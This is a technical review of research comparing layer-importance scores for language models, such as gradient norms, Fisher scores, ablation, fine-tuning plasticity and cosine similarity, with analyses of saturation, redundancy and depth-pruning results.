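All eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters have a negative correlation, averaging −0.39. The correlation is strongest in the smaller Llama models. In several Qwen models it is close to values that unrelated rankings would often produce, and in Qwen3-14B it is nearly zero, at −0.06. The consistent sign is better evidence than most of the individual values, but the eight models come from only two families, so they are not independent tests.

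The negative relation disappears in the two largest models. In Qwen3-32B, removing early layers still does the most damage, but fine-tuning also changes some early layers a lot. For many tasks, the layers it changes most include layers 4 to 6 as well as layers 60 to 63. Only two of the models have more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the correlation would stay near zero or become positive in larger ones.

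In the four main Mamba models, the correlation was between +0.22 and +0.28, so layers whose removal did more damage also tended to change more. The correlation was +0.54 in RWKV6-3B, which also has a recurrent state, but −0.02 in Falcon-Mamba-7B, so not every state-space model has a clear positive relation.

Zamba2-2.7B combines both designs, with attention in nine of its 54 layers. These nine layers (16.7% of the total) account for 36.3% of the change in LoRA fine-tuning but only 10.4% of the total ablation score. The contrast between the designs therefore appears within a single model, though the model's overall correlation of +0.05 does not show it.

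### How robust is the negative relation?

The correlation stays negative without layer 0 in every transformer up to 14 billion parameters, so layer 0 alone does not explain the negative correlation in those models. On average, layer 0 accounts for 62% of the total ablation score in the transformers, compared with 19% in the Mamba models.

That result is less informative than it seems, because a rank correlation does not reflect how much larger layer 0's score is. Suppose layer 0 ranks first by ablation and last by plasticity in a 28-layer model, and the orders of the other 27 layers are unrelated. The overall correlation would be only about −0.10, so layer 0 alone could not produce a value such as −0.47.

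The use of LoRA may not explain the negative relation to ablation, because ordinary fine-tuning changed broadly the same layers most. When Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of 13 models, the rank correlations between the two methods in how much each layer changed ranged from 0.30 to 0.96. The relation between a layer's change and its ablation score remained negative in all eight transformers tested.

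A third check gives more mixed results. Ablation removes a whole layer, but LoRA trains only some of its matrices, so the two scores might describe different parts of the layer. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for attention and MLP sublayers separately:

| Model | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.58 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.07 | +0.15 |

The negative relation still holds in Llama but not in Qwen. The paper presents the Llama result as ruling out a mismatch between the parts, but a mismatch remains possible in at least Qwen.

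Even where the two scores are negatively correlated, their top-ranked layers can look almost unrelated rather than opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, the six layers with the highest ablation scores and the six most plastic layers overlapped by 15% for attention, 17% for MLPs and 27% for whole layers. Two random choices would overlap by about 19%.

Ablation can also rank layers differently depending on which part of each layer it removes. The rank correlation between the damage from removing each layer's attention and the damage from removing its MLP was +0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.03 in Qwen3-8B. So a score computed on whole layers can match the importance of one sublayer but not the other. The plasticity of the two sublayers was much more consistent, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.66 in the two models.

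### Does training the most plastic layers cause more forgetting?

If fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a few layers, training on a second task might overwrite what those layers learned from the first. Abbes and colleagues tested this by choosing the most or least plastic layers for task A, usually six, and training only those layers on task A and then on task B. They measured forgetting as the perplexity on task A after training on task B, divided by the perplexity before it.

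In the transformers, the average ratio was 3.24 for the most plastic layers and 2.33 for the least plastic. In the state-space models, the averages were 2.11 and 2.00, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that negative correlations between ablation and plasticity are associated with a bottleneck in the late layers, where tasks interfere with each other.

A high ratio can also come from learning task A well in the first place. In the transformers, perplexity on task A before the second round of training averaged 1.71 with the most plastic layers and 2.00 with the least plastic. The researchers argue that this 17% gap is too small to explain the 39% gap in forgetting. It does explain almost half of it, though. Multiplying the average starting perplexity by the average ratio gives a rough estimate of how well each model could still do task A at the end:

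| Model | Forgetting, most plastic | Forgetting, least plastic | Final perplexity, most plastic | Final perplexity, least plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.67 | 2.19 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.86 | 2.57 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.83 | 2.67 | 12.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.66 | 2.22 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.85 | 2.18 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

By this estimate, two of the five models ended up slightly better at task A after training their most plastic layers than after training their least plastic ones. Only Qwen3-0.6B ended up much worse. The products of averages are only approximate, but they suggest that the choice of layers affects final performance much less consistently than it affects the ratio.

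The average for state-space models also hides differences between models. In Mamba-370M, the most plastic layers had a much higher ratio (2.93 against 1.48), but in Mamba-2.8B they had a lower one (2.68 against 3.45). The choice of layers may therefore have mattered in each model, even though there was no overall difference.

The researchers also compared these choices with elastic weight consolidation, a Fisher-based penalty, applied while training all the layers. In Mamba-790M, the penalty led to the least forgetting, with a median ratio of 1.45, compared with 1.68 when training only the least plastic layers. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, training only the least plastic layers worked better.

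Pang and colleagues independently found support for the idea that the choice of layers affects forgetting. They trained LoRA matrices only in layers with an input–output similarity below 0.85, which tend to have high Fisher scores. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B scored 58.1% on common-sense tests, compared with 43.8% when they trained every layer and 59.1% before training. Its mathematics score was also slightly higher than when they trained every layer, at 66.9% compared with 65.8%.

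Training fewer layers can itself reduce forgetting, so they also tried training the same number of layers chosen at random. In Llama-3.2-1B, common-sense accuracy was 27.1% with random layers and 31.8% with the selected ones, so the selection mattered, at least in this model.

These results fit those of Abbes and colleagues, who found that layers with high Fisher scores tended to be less plastic in their transformers. Both experiments support training layers that would otherwise change little. The 17-model study recommends placing LoRA matrices away from the early layers with high ablation scores. This is puzzling, because layers with high ablation scores tend to be less plastic in these transformers.

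### The same small model on two tasks

Gradients can agree with ablation better on one task than on another, even when the architecture is the same. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven whole numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven.

The experiment scored 20 components (the 16 attention heads and four MLPs) instead of whole layers. The gradient score was again the gradient norm, divided by the square root of the number of weights so that large components would not automatically score higher. For ablation, Ye replaced each component's output with its average and measured the fall in accuracy.

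The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Replacing outputs with zeros gave 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement does not explain the difference. The sorting result ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across training runs. Two unrelated rankings of 20 components typically have a correlation about 0.23 above or below zero, so the −0.18 is just as compatible with no relation as with Ye's interpretation, that gradients can predict the opposite of the truth.

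In the sorting models, heads in layer 1 often had large gradients but low ablation scores, while heads in layer 3, the last layer, often had small gradients but high ablation scores. The average gradient norm of the heads fell from 0.172 in layer 1 to 0.052 in layer 3.

The heads with large gradients still mattered, however. Removing one of the heads whose importance the gradient norm had apparently overstated reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of them together reduced it by 43.8 points. This resembles the earlier geography example, where the model could lose either layer but not both.

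Ye reports that joint removal was 14 times as harmful as the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss from removing one component, not by the sum of the losses. With about 3.5 overrated heads per run, the individual losses would total roughly 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that total, which is still strong evidence that the heads compensate for one another.

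Single ablations may therefore have underrated these heads as much as gradients overrated them. When Ye removed the two most overrated components, as judged by single ablation, from the sorting models, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 points for the two most underrated. In the reversal models, accuracy fell by only 10.1 points for the supposedly overrated pair and by 36.4 for the supposedly underrated pair. The losses varied widely between runs.

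Ye argues that gradients should do even worse in large language models, which have more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms. That is possible, but the toy models also differ in other ways. Each has only four layers and learned a single task, and the tests used lists longer than any in training. A component's importance may be different on these longer lists than on the lists used in training.

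The pattern across depth also differs between the sorting models and the pretrained transformers. In the sorting models, early heads had large gradients and late heads had high ablation scores. In the pretrained transformers that Abbes and colleagues studied, ablation scores were concentrated in early layers and rose with the gradient norms. The toy experiment shows that changing the task is enough to weaken the agreement, but we can't infer from it how strong the agreement will be in a large language model, or which layers' gradient scores will be too high.

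### Comparisons with simpler scores

Scores that need no gradients can also agree closely with ablation. *GatePrune* (2025) scores attention sublayers using only their query and key weights, without running any text through the model. Across the 40 attention sublayers of LLaMA-13B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in perplexity from removing each one. That is much higher than the 0.47 for gradient norms, but the gradient-norm figure is for whole layers of a different model.

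The size of the change a layer makes is a less reliable guide to the effect of removing it in two small models that combine attention with other mechanisms. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, 2026) measured how much each layer changed the residual stream, relative to the stream's length. They compared this with the average fall in accuracy on MMLU and a set of science questions when they removed the layer or one of its components.

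The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, was 0.547 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.265 in Falcon-H1-0.5B. One layer may account for part of the Qwen result, because a single extreme value can raise an ordinary correlation considerably. Qwen's first layer changed the stream by 1.98 times the stream's length, compared with an average of about 0.5 for the other layers, and removing it caused the second-largest fall in accuracy.

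Borobia and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between predictions with and without each component, using a technique that reads predictions from the model's internal vectors. The divergence had almost no correlation with the fall in accuracy, at −0.070 in Qwen and −0.005 in Falcon. So two measures of the effect of removing a component can disagree even when neither uses gradients. The researchers also used different texts for the two measures, 512 tokens of Wikipedia for the divergence and exam questions for the accuracy.

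### Gradient times activation inside one layer

Of the scores in these comparisons, gradient times activation is the most similar to gradient times weight. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, applied it to features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations into thousands of components, most of them inactive at any one time. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient, took the absolute value and averaged over texts.

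On 1,000 randomly chosen features, the score had a rank correlation of 0.838 with exact activation patching, which changes a feature's activation and measures the effect on the model's output. The correlation was above 0.95 among the top 5% of features. For this kind of intervention, one backward pass gave nearly the same ranking as many separate experiments.

Agreement with ablation was much weaker. The correlation was 0.36 when Sarkar and Deka set features to zero and 0.19 when they replaced them with their average values. The 0.19 was not clearly different from zero. Both correlations must come from far fewer than 1,000 features, because 0.19 across 1,000 features would be clearly different from zero.

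The weak result for zeroing is unexpected, because gradient times activation is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting an activation to zero, just as gradient times weight is for a weight. It should agree with zeroing better than with most other interventions, unless the linear estimate is inaccurate for a change that large or the smaller sample is unrepresentative. The comparison also ranks features within one layer, so even the correlation of 0.838 is not evidence that the score would rank whole layers correctly.

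## Why do the scores come apart?

Gradient-times-weight and Fisher scores use derivatives computed on the intact model, while ablation removes an entire layer. The scores should agree when removing the layer is a small enough change for the first or second derivative to predict its effect.

### When is removal a small step?

Put a gate $m$ on a layer's output and let $\ell(m)$ be the loss at each gate value. Expanding around the intact model gives

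$$\ell(0)-\ell(1) = -\ell'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell''(1) - \dots$$

The left side is the ablation score. The first term on the right is the gradient estimate, which is accurate if all the later terms are much smaller. Fisher information can substitute for the second term, so a Fisher score predicts the effect of removal well only if that term dominates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, check this condition by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order term. For a gate, this ratio is $|\ell''(1)|/(2|\ell'(1)|)$. A ratio far below 1 suggests that the gradient estimate is reliable, and a ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

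Two scores can rank layers identically even when their values differ. If every estimate were a tenth of the real damage, the order would still be right. Two layers also keep their order as long as the errors in their estimates add up to less than the gap between their true scores. This may be why the scores agree better about regions of a model than about neighbouring layers, whose true scores are often close.

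Abbes and colleagues argue that the gradient norm, ablation and plasticity coincide only if the removal is infinitesimal or the loss is exactly quadratic with equal curvature in every direction.

*GradMAP* uses a first-order expansion to bound the damage from removal, so its argument for ranking layers by gradient size assumes a small step.

Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that the small-step condition often fails for large parts of a model. They replaced a component's activation with its activation on an altered prompt and compared the real effect with the gradient estimate. The table gives median relative errors:

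| Component | Gradient estimate | With second derivative added |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, four models | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP output, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream, two models | 42–45% | 14% |

The estimate works well for single heads but is off by almost half for the output of an MLP sublayer. A layer contains both an MLP and attention heads, so the error for a layer is probably at least as large.

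Agreement also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient estimates with real replacements across the layers of two robot-control models. The rank correlation was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 in π0.5, where it was not distinguishable from zero.

One backward pass can give much better estimates if it uses something other than the ordinary gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on a name-completion task. Gradient estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.006 with the real effects. Replacing the gradients with coefficients from a different set of backward rules raised the correlation to 0.956.

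### Saturation

A derivative can be close to zero because the model is already confident. Suppose only one layer, A, contributes to the answer on some text, and it puts the right token's logit $z = 12$ above that of the only alternative. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, or about 0.000006. Reducing $z$ slightly hardly changes the loss, but removing A makes the two tokens equally likely.

Now suppose that on another text, a different layer, B, supplies a logit of only 1:

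| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit supplied | 12 | 1 |
| Size of gradient times contribution | 0.00007 | 0.27 |
| Half its square | 0.000000003 | 0.036 |
| Rise in loss when removed | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Removing A does almost twice as much damage as removing B, as the ablation scores in the last row show, but B's gradient score is about 3,600 times higher. The empirical Fisher estimate for the gate, in the third row, squares the gradients, which makes the contrast even greater.

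Drawing the labels from the model's own predictions raises the Fisher estimate for A to 0.00044, which is over 100,000 times the empirical value but still about 1,600 times too low. Zhang and Wang's ratio is 6 for this layer, so the estimate would be unreliable by their check. Adding the second derivative would not fix the estimate, because the predicted rise from the two terms together is only 0.0005.

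*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the same problem for connections between components, where a connection with zero gradient scores zero however much its activation changes. More calibration texts do not solve the problem, because a layer that matters mainly when the model is confident has a small gradient on all of those texts. Li and Janson note more generally that gradients remain local even when averaged over many inputs.

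Gradients shrink as predictions become nearly certain, so gradient-times-weight and Fisher scores favour layers that help with uncertain predictions. Ablation also counts the predictions that a layer makes nearly certain. For this reason alone, ablation can disagree with the other two scores on the same texts, and the disagreement should be larger on easy texts, where more predictions are nearly certain.

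### Redundancy

Suppose instead that two layers each add 6 to the logit. Removing one leaves a logit of 6, so the loss rises by only 0.0025. Removing both raises it by 0.69, about 280 times as much.

Each layer's gradient score is 0.00004, roughly half that of the single layer that supplied 12, but its ablation score is 280 times lower than that layer's. Ablation therefore distinguishes a layer that has a substitute from one that does not, while the gradient score barely does. Neither score shows that the model needs at least one of the two layers. Self-repair affects ablation scores similarly, except that the later layer increases its contribution only after the earlier one is removed.

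First-order scores cannot represent redundancy, because the estimate for a pair is always the sum of the two separate estimates. Second-order estimates include a cross term for each pair. Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, use these terms to choose sets of layers to delete. They put one gate on each layer and record its slope $g_i$ on 2,048 calibration samples. The estimated damage from removing a set $S$ is then proportional to

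$$\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} \overline{g_i\, g_j}$$

If two layers help on the same texts, their slopes have the same sign there, and the cross term adds to the predicted damage from removing both. If one helps where the other hurts, the cross term is negative. For the two layers that supply 6 each, the formula predicts that removing both does four times as much damage as removing one. This estimate is in the right direction but far below the true factor of 280.

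Like Theis and colleagues, Jansen and colleagues found that including the first-order term made their results worse, so they leave it out. However, their published formula subtracts that term, while the Taylor expansion adds it. If their code also subtracts it, the term makes useful layers look safe to remove, which could explain the poor results.

### Position in the stack

Where a layer sits also affects its gradient. Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that enters layer $l$ in a model with $N$ layers. Then

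$$g_l = g_N + \sum_{k=l}^{N-1} J_k^{\top} g_{k+1}$$

Here $g_N$ is the gradient at the end of the stack, and $J_k^{\top}$ carries a gradient back through the computation of layer $k$. The sum has a term for every layer when computed for layer 0, but only one term when computed for the last layer.

*CascadeFormer* (Ahmad, Cao and Yun, 2026) defines a layer's gradient fan-in as the number of signals that reach it. In the paper's count for an eight-layer model, fan-in falls from 9 at the first layer to 2 at the last. The paper proposes that late layers contribute less because their gradients combine fewer signals and so carry less varied information during training.

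More terms do not guarantee a larger gradient, because the terms can cancel, so the researchers measured the gradients. They trained a 16-layer transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters on seven billion tokens, and also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks. They then added up each layer's gradient norm over all of training. This total fell with depth in both networks, and the decline was close to linear in the transformer.

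They then bypassed each layer of the trained networks. The rank correlation between a layer's accumulated gradient norm and the damage from bypassing it was 0.62 in the transformer and 0.83 in ResNet-50. It was 0.99 in a transformer trained with extra losses at intermediate depths, but they treat that as a consistency check because the extra losses act directly on the early layers.

These correlations may only reflect the order of the layers. Ahmad, Cao and Yun report that the gradient norms follow the same order as the fan-in, which is the order of the layers. If the match is exact, ranking the transformer's layers from first to last would give the same correlation of 0.62 with ablation, and the gradients would add no information about which individual layers matter.

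Two further experiments test whether small gradients cause late layers to matter less. In one, the researchers rescaled the gradients during training so that every layer's gradient had the same norm. Removing the late layers then did even less damage than before.

The result fits their view that gradient size is not the problem, but the test is weaker than it looks. They trained with a version of Adam, which already divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so multiplying a layer's gradients by a steady factor hardly changes how far its weights move.

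In the other experiment, an eight-layer model ran its last four layers two, three, three and five times, reusing the same weights. This raised the fan-in of those layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20. Their gradients became larger than those of the early layers, and removing them did more damage than removing any of the first four.

This supports the fan-in account, but there is a simpler explanation. The repeated layers perform 13 of the model's 17 steps, and bypassing one presumably removes all its repetitions. Removing five steps might do more damage than removing one, even if the variety of gradients during training made no difference.

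Ahmad, Cao and Yun also compared accumulated gradients with a Taylor score, the sum of absolute gradient-weight products on a small calibration set. Both were used to delete layers from the 16-layer transformer, which had a perplexity of 17.9 when intact:

| Layers deleted | Perplexity, accumulated gradients | Perplexity, Taylor score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 ± 0.1 | 24.7 ± 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.2 ± 0.1 | 127.7 ± 15.1 |
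| 4 | 59.8 ± 1.8 | 4,715 ± 4,166 |

They attribute the wide spread to Taylor rankings that change with the random seed. Ranking a few layers differently could produce such a spread if one of them is essential to the model. With four layers deleted, accuracy on a common-sense test was nearly the same for both methods (33.4% and 33.6%), so the instability shows up mainly in perplexity.

The comparison also shows that two gradient-based scores can disagree sharply. The accumulated score covers all of training and leaves out the weights, while the Taylor score uses the finished model and includes them. Kim and colleagues also found that summing the absolute values of gradient times weight gave low scores to early layers that their models needed. Multiplying by the weights can apparently cancel out the higher scores that early layers get from their position.

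All the evidence for the fan-in account comes from models with at most 1.2 billion parameters. The accumulated score requires gradients saved during training, so outsiders cannot compute it for most published models.

### Absorption

Later layers can shrink or enlarge a disturbance. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream response, rather than the component's own curvature, causes most of the error in gradient estimates. The curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

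Gradient estimates are sometimes too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), for example, reports estimates about twice as large as the real effects for connections between components. The loss is a convex function of the logits, so if the logits changed in proportion to the gate, the straight-line estimate could never exceed the ablation score. An overestimate of the increase in loss from closing a gate must therefore come from the way the rest of the network responds.

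Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this response in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* by adding random noise to the output of one layer at a time. At each later layer, they measured the relative drift, which is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed streams divided by the length of the undisturbed stream.

They first used noise equal to 1% of the stream's length, which is roughly how much deleting some of a layer's weights disturbs the stream. In LLaMA-2-7B, later layers amplified noise added at an early layer. When the noise was added at a middle or late layer, the relative drift shrank with depth, and the stream turned back towards its original direction. Layers only a few positions apart could differ considerably.

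With noise of only 0.01%, the relative drift grew with depth wherever the noise entered, even in layers that had absorbed larger noise. A gradient describes the response to an infinitely small disturbance, so this evidence suggests it would miss the absorption and overstate the effect of disturbing middle and late layers.

Jing and colleagues suggest that the network's nonlinear parts, such as normalisation and the attention weights, start to matter when disturbances are larger. Normalisation alone does not seem to be the main reason gradient estimates fail. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 small with a version retrained to work without normalisation, and gradient estimates on the residual stream were no more accurate in the retrained version.

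Part of the apparent absorption may come from how it is measured. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a disturbance of constant size shrinks relative to the stream even if no layer responds to the disturbance. This growth cannot explain why small and large disturbances behave differently, because it is the same in both cases.

Rounding might explain the apparent amplification, however. Jing and colleagues use 16-bit arithmetic, which can round a number by up to about 0.05%, five times the size of the smaller disturbance. If they used it for the injections too, rounding differences could build up with depth and look like amplification. They argue that the smooth transition between the two patterns rules out numerical artefacts, but the influence of rounding would also fade smoothly as the noise grew. Repeating the test at higher precision would show whether rounding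 is the cause.

The measurements at 1% seem to contain useful information. The researchers divided the relative drift at the last layer by the drift where the noise entered, and used this ratio to adjust how many weights an existing method deleted from each layer. With 70% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights deleted, the adjustment lowered perplexity from 30.55 to 23.19, while an adjustment based on random numbers raised it to 36.72.

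It is uncertain how far this carries over to removing whole layers. In the small Qwen model that Borobia and colleagues tested, a typical layer changed the stream by about half its length, so removing one disturbs the stream by far more than 1%. Later layers might absorb even more of that disturbance, or it might be too large for them to correct.

### Integrating along the gate

The exact ablation score, as explained earlier, is minus the average slope over all gate values from 0 to 1:

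$$\ell(0)-\ell(1) = -\int_0^1 \ell'(m)\,dm$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and requires only that the loss change smoothly with the gate. In the saturation example, the size of the slope is 0.00007 at a gate value of 1, 0.03 at 0.5 and 6 at 0. About 93% of the damage occurs after the gate falls below 0.25. Averaging the size of the slope at five evenly spaced values (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) gives 0.63, close to the true damage of 0.69.

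The integral brings gradient scores into agreement with ablation, but it is an inefficient way to score layers. Computing it with ten gate values for each of 32 layers takes 320 forward and backward passes, while ordinary ablation gives the exact answer in 33 forward passes. Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 25 days on one GPU for each task.

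The integral also shows how the damage builds as a layer's gate closes. Two layers can have the same ablation score even if performance drops as soon as the gate begins to close on one, but only when the gate is nearly shut on the other. A gradient score would rate the first layer much higher.

Published tests appear to cover heads and connections rather than gates on whole layers. Zhang and Wang compared the integral with the true effects of replacing the five most influential heads, and measured the average error relative to the range of those effects. On a name-completion task with ten steps, the error was 3.3% in GPT-2 small and 17.3% in Pythia-410M. Using 35 steps did not reduce the error in Pythia (18.5%), which suggests that the integral and the replacement were not measuring quite the same change.

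Closing all the gates together takes much less compute, because each step gives a slope for every layer at once. Ten steps take ten forward and backward passes, however many layers the model has. But each layer's integral then becomes its share of the damage from removing all the layers, rather than its ablation score.

The difference matters for redundant layers. If two layers each supply a logit of 6, integrating along one gate gives 0.0025, the same as ablation. Integrating as both gates close together gives each layer 0.35, which is half the damage from removing both and, in this case, also its Shapley value. The joint integral gives these layers a much higher score because ablation removes only one layer at a time, and the other can replace it.

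Its main weakness is that it takes the model through states where every layer is partly faded, which never happens in training. Stretches where the total loss is nearly flat can also distort the shares, because large slopes for different layers may cancel in the total but still count towards each layer's score. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found a related problem in image classifiers, and leaving out the flat stretches made the scores more faithful to the model.

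## Which score finds the layers that can be removed with least damage?

Researchers can compare scores through depth pruning, which means deleting whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. They use each score to choose, say, eight of a model's 32 layers, delete them, and test which of the smaller models performs best. Without retraining, ablation measured by accuracy on the intended tasks has the strongest results. But no score is best in every study, and retraining can shrink the differences until even choosing layers at random is competitive.

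Removing the lowest-scored layers tests only the bottom of a ranking. If two scores rank the same eight layers lowest in a 32-layer model, they produce the same smaller model, even if they put the other 24 in opposite orders. The test also removes all eight layers at once, while most scores rate layers one at a time and so miss pairs in which either layer can make up for the loss of the other. If researchers retrain the smaller model before testing it, the result also depends partly on how easily training repairs the damage.

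### What the gradient-times-weight score misses

In an early comparison from 2024, Kim and colleagues tested three scores on the 32-layer LLaMA-7B: ablation, measured by perplexity; the absolute gradient-times-weight score; and the sum of the weights' absolute values. After deleting about 20% or 35% of the model's parameters, they retrained each smaller model briefly with LoRA. The "protected" versions use the Taylor+ rule, which keeps the first four and last two layers.

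| Score | Perplexity, 20% deleted | Accuracy, 20% deleted | Perplexity, 35% deleted | Accuracy, 35% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 7,721 | 34.4% | 8,490 | 34.9% |
| Size of weights, protected | 19.4 | 56.1% | 36.9 | 49.3% |
| Gradient times weight | 3,632 | 35.5% | 7,667 | 35.3% |
| Gradient times weight, protected | 20.2 | 63.5% | 33.2 | 55.4% |
| Ablation | 17.7 | 61.9% | 23.1 | 55.2% |

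The intact model had a perplexity of 12.6 and an accuracy of 66.3%. Guessing would give about 36% on these seven tests, so the models pruned with the unprotected gradient-times-weight score had lost essentially all their ability, and retraining did not restore it. The score rates essential early layers as unimportant.

The protection rule accounts for much of the recovery. With 20% removed, the protected size score, which uses neither text nor gradients, gave slightly better perplexity than protected gradient times weight, but its accuracy was 7.4 percentage points lower. Ablation works without the rule because removing the first or last layers raises perplexity sharply, so those layers already get high scores.

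Ablation gave better perplexity at both sizes, and protected gradient times weight gave slightly better accuracy. The same was true for Vicuna-13B, a larger model. The accuracy advantage may not be robust, however, because both scores led to an accuracy of 61.7% when Kim and colleagues used 1,000 calibration passages instead of ten on LLaMA-7B.

### Simply cutting the last layers

A score should at least do better than a rule that ignores the model's weights and outputs. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, tested one such rule, which deletes the layers nearest the output. They removed eight layers from three models and six from the smaller Gemma2-2B, then retrained each model with LoRA on general instructions. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests:

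| Choice of layers | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Gemma2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 54.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| Last layers | 49.1% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| Ablation (perplexity) | 45.5% | 40.8% | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Gradient times weight | 29.6% | 48.7% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| Cosine score | 39.3% | 41.9% | 49.5% | 40.8% |
| Random | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.4% | 31.1% |

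Cutting the last layers worked best in three models and was a close second in Gemma. Lu and colleagues conclude that this simple rule is more reliable than the elaborate scores.

The lead from removing the last layers comes almost entirely from two of the eight tests, MMLU and a Chinese counterpart. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.4% on MMLU with its last layers removed, close to the intact model's 67.9%. With the layers chosen by ablation removed instead, it scored 33.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On the other six tests, averaged over the four models, ablation was slightly ahead, at 50.9% against 50.2%. Removing the last layers is therefore a good way to preserve exam performance, but these results do not show that those layers are generally the most dispensable.

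The gradient-times-weight score had no protection rule here. It collapsed in Vicuna-7B, much as it did in LLaMA-7B, but did better than any other score in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, using 30 or 50 calibration passages instead of ten or fewer changed the choice of layers and raised accuracy from 36% to 55%, above the 52.7% from cutting the last layers. This comparison is uncertain because the main results give 48.0%, not 36%, for the same score with ten passages.

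The retraining method mattered at least as much as the choice of layers. Lu and colleagues also tried replacing LoRA with ordinary training of the output step and the last three remaining layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 52.7% to 58.1% when the last layers were removed, and from 48.0% to 57.0% when the layers to remove were chosen by gradient times weight. The gap between the two choices shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 1.1.

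In the later conference version of the paper, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that cutting the last layers and retraining this way beats existing pruning methods by 5.62–17.27% on Llama-3.1-8B and by 4.34–9.59% on Llama-3-70B. These figures reflect both the choice of layers and the retraining method, so they do not show how much the choice contributed.

Rescoring the layers after each deletion helped in *GradMAP* but did not reliably help in Lu and colleagues' experiments. With gradient times weight and the second retraining method, deleting one layer at a time reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.0% to 37.5%. Unlike *GradMAP*, Lu and colleagues retrained the model after every deletion, and they suspect that so much training made it lose what it had learned.

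### Why a small turn can matter

The cosine score is popular for pruning because it is quick to compute and intuitive. If a layer's output points in almost the same direction as its input, the layer seems to do little.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this reasoning can fail completely. For any small positive number $\epsilon$ and any set of distinct texts with labels, there is a decoder-only transformer with these properties:

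- The transformer labels every text correctly.
- One of its middle layers has a cosine score of $\epsilon$, the lowest of all its layers.
- Without that layer, it labels every text incorrectly.

Their construction relies on later layers amplifying a small change. Suppose the residual stream has three entries, and a late layer makes the model output "yes" if the second entry is positive and "no" if it is negative. An earlier layer changes the stream from $(100, -1, 0)$ to $(100, 1, 0)$. The cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.9998, so the earlier layer's cosine score is only 0.0002, but removing that layer changes the output from "yes" to "no".

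For the construction to work, the other layers must also have higher scores without contributing more. A layer can do this by making large changes to entries that do not affect the prediction. For example, a layer that changes $(100, 1, 0)$ to $(100, 1, 100)$ has a cosine score of 0.29, but if nothing later uses the third entry, removing the layer does not change the prediction.

The theorem shows only that such transformers can exist. To test how well the score works in trained models, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured performance on ten datasets. They left out the layers at both ends, which are easy to recognise as important. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in performance was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations are negative because removing layers with higher scores tended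 to reduce performance more, as the score is meant to predict. But the score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in Pythia and about 2% in OLMo.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the most striking exception. It barely changes the vector's direction, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets and left the model at the level of guessing on a set of difficult science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute the drop to the same kind of amplification they used in the proof.

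They also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. The correlations are more informative than this figure, because matching the exact rank among 28 layers is a very demanding test. A random ranking would fail it 96.4% of the time, and even a good score would often confuse neighbouring ranks.

Others have tried to improve the score instead of replacing it. *SimDiff* (2026) combines cosine similarity with two measures of the difference between a layer's input and output, one of which is sensitive to rare, large changes. It reports keeping over 91% of LLaMA2-7B's performance after deleting a quarter of the model.

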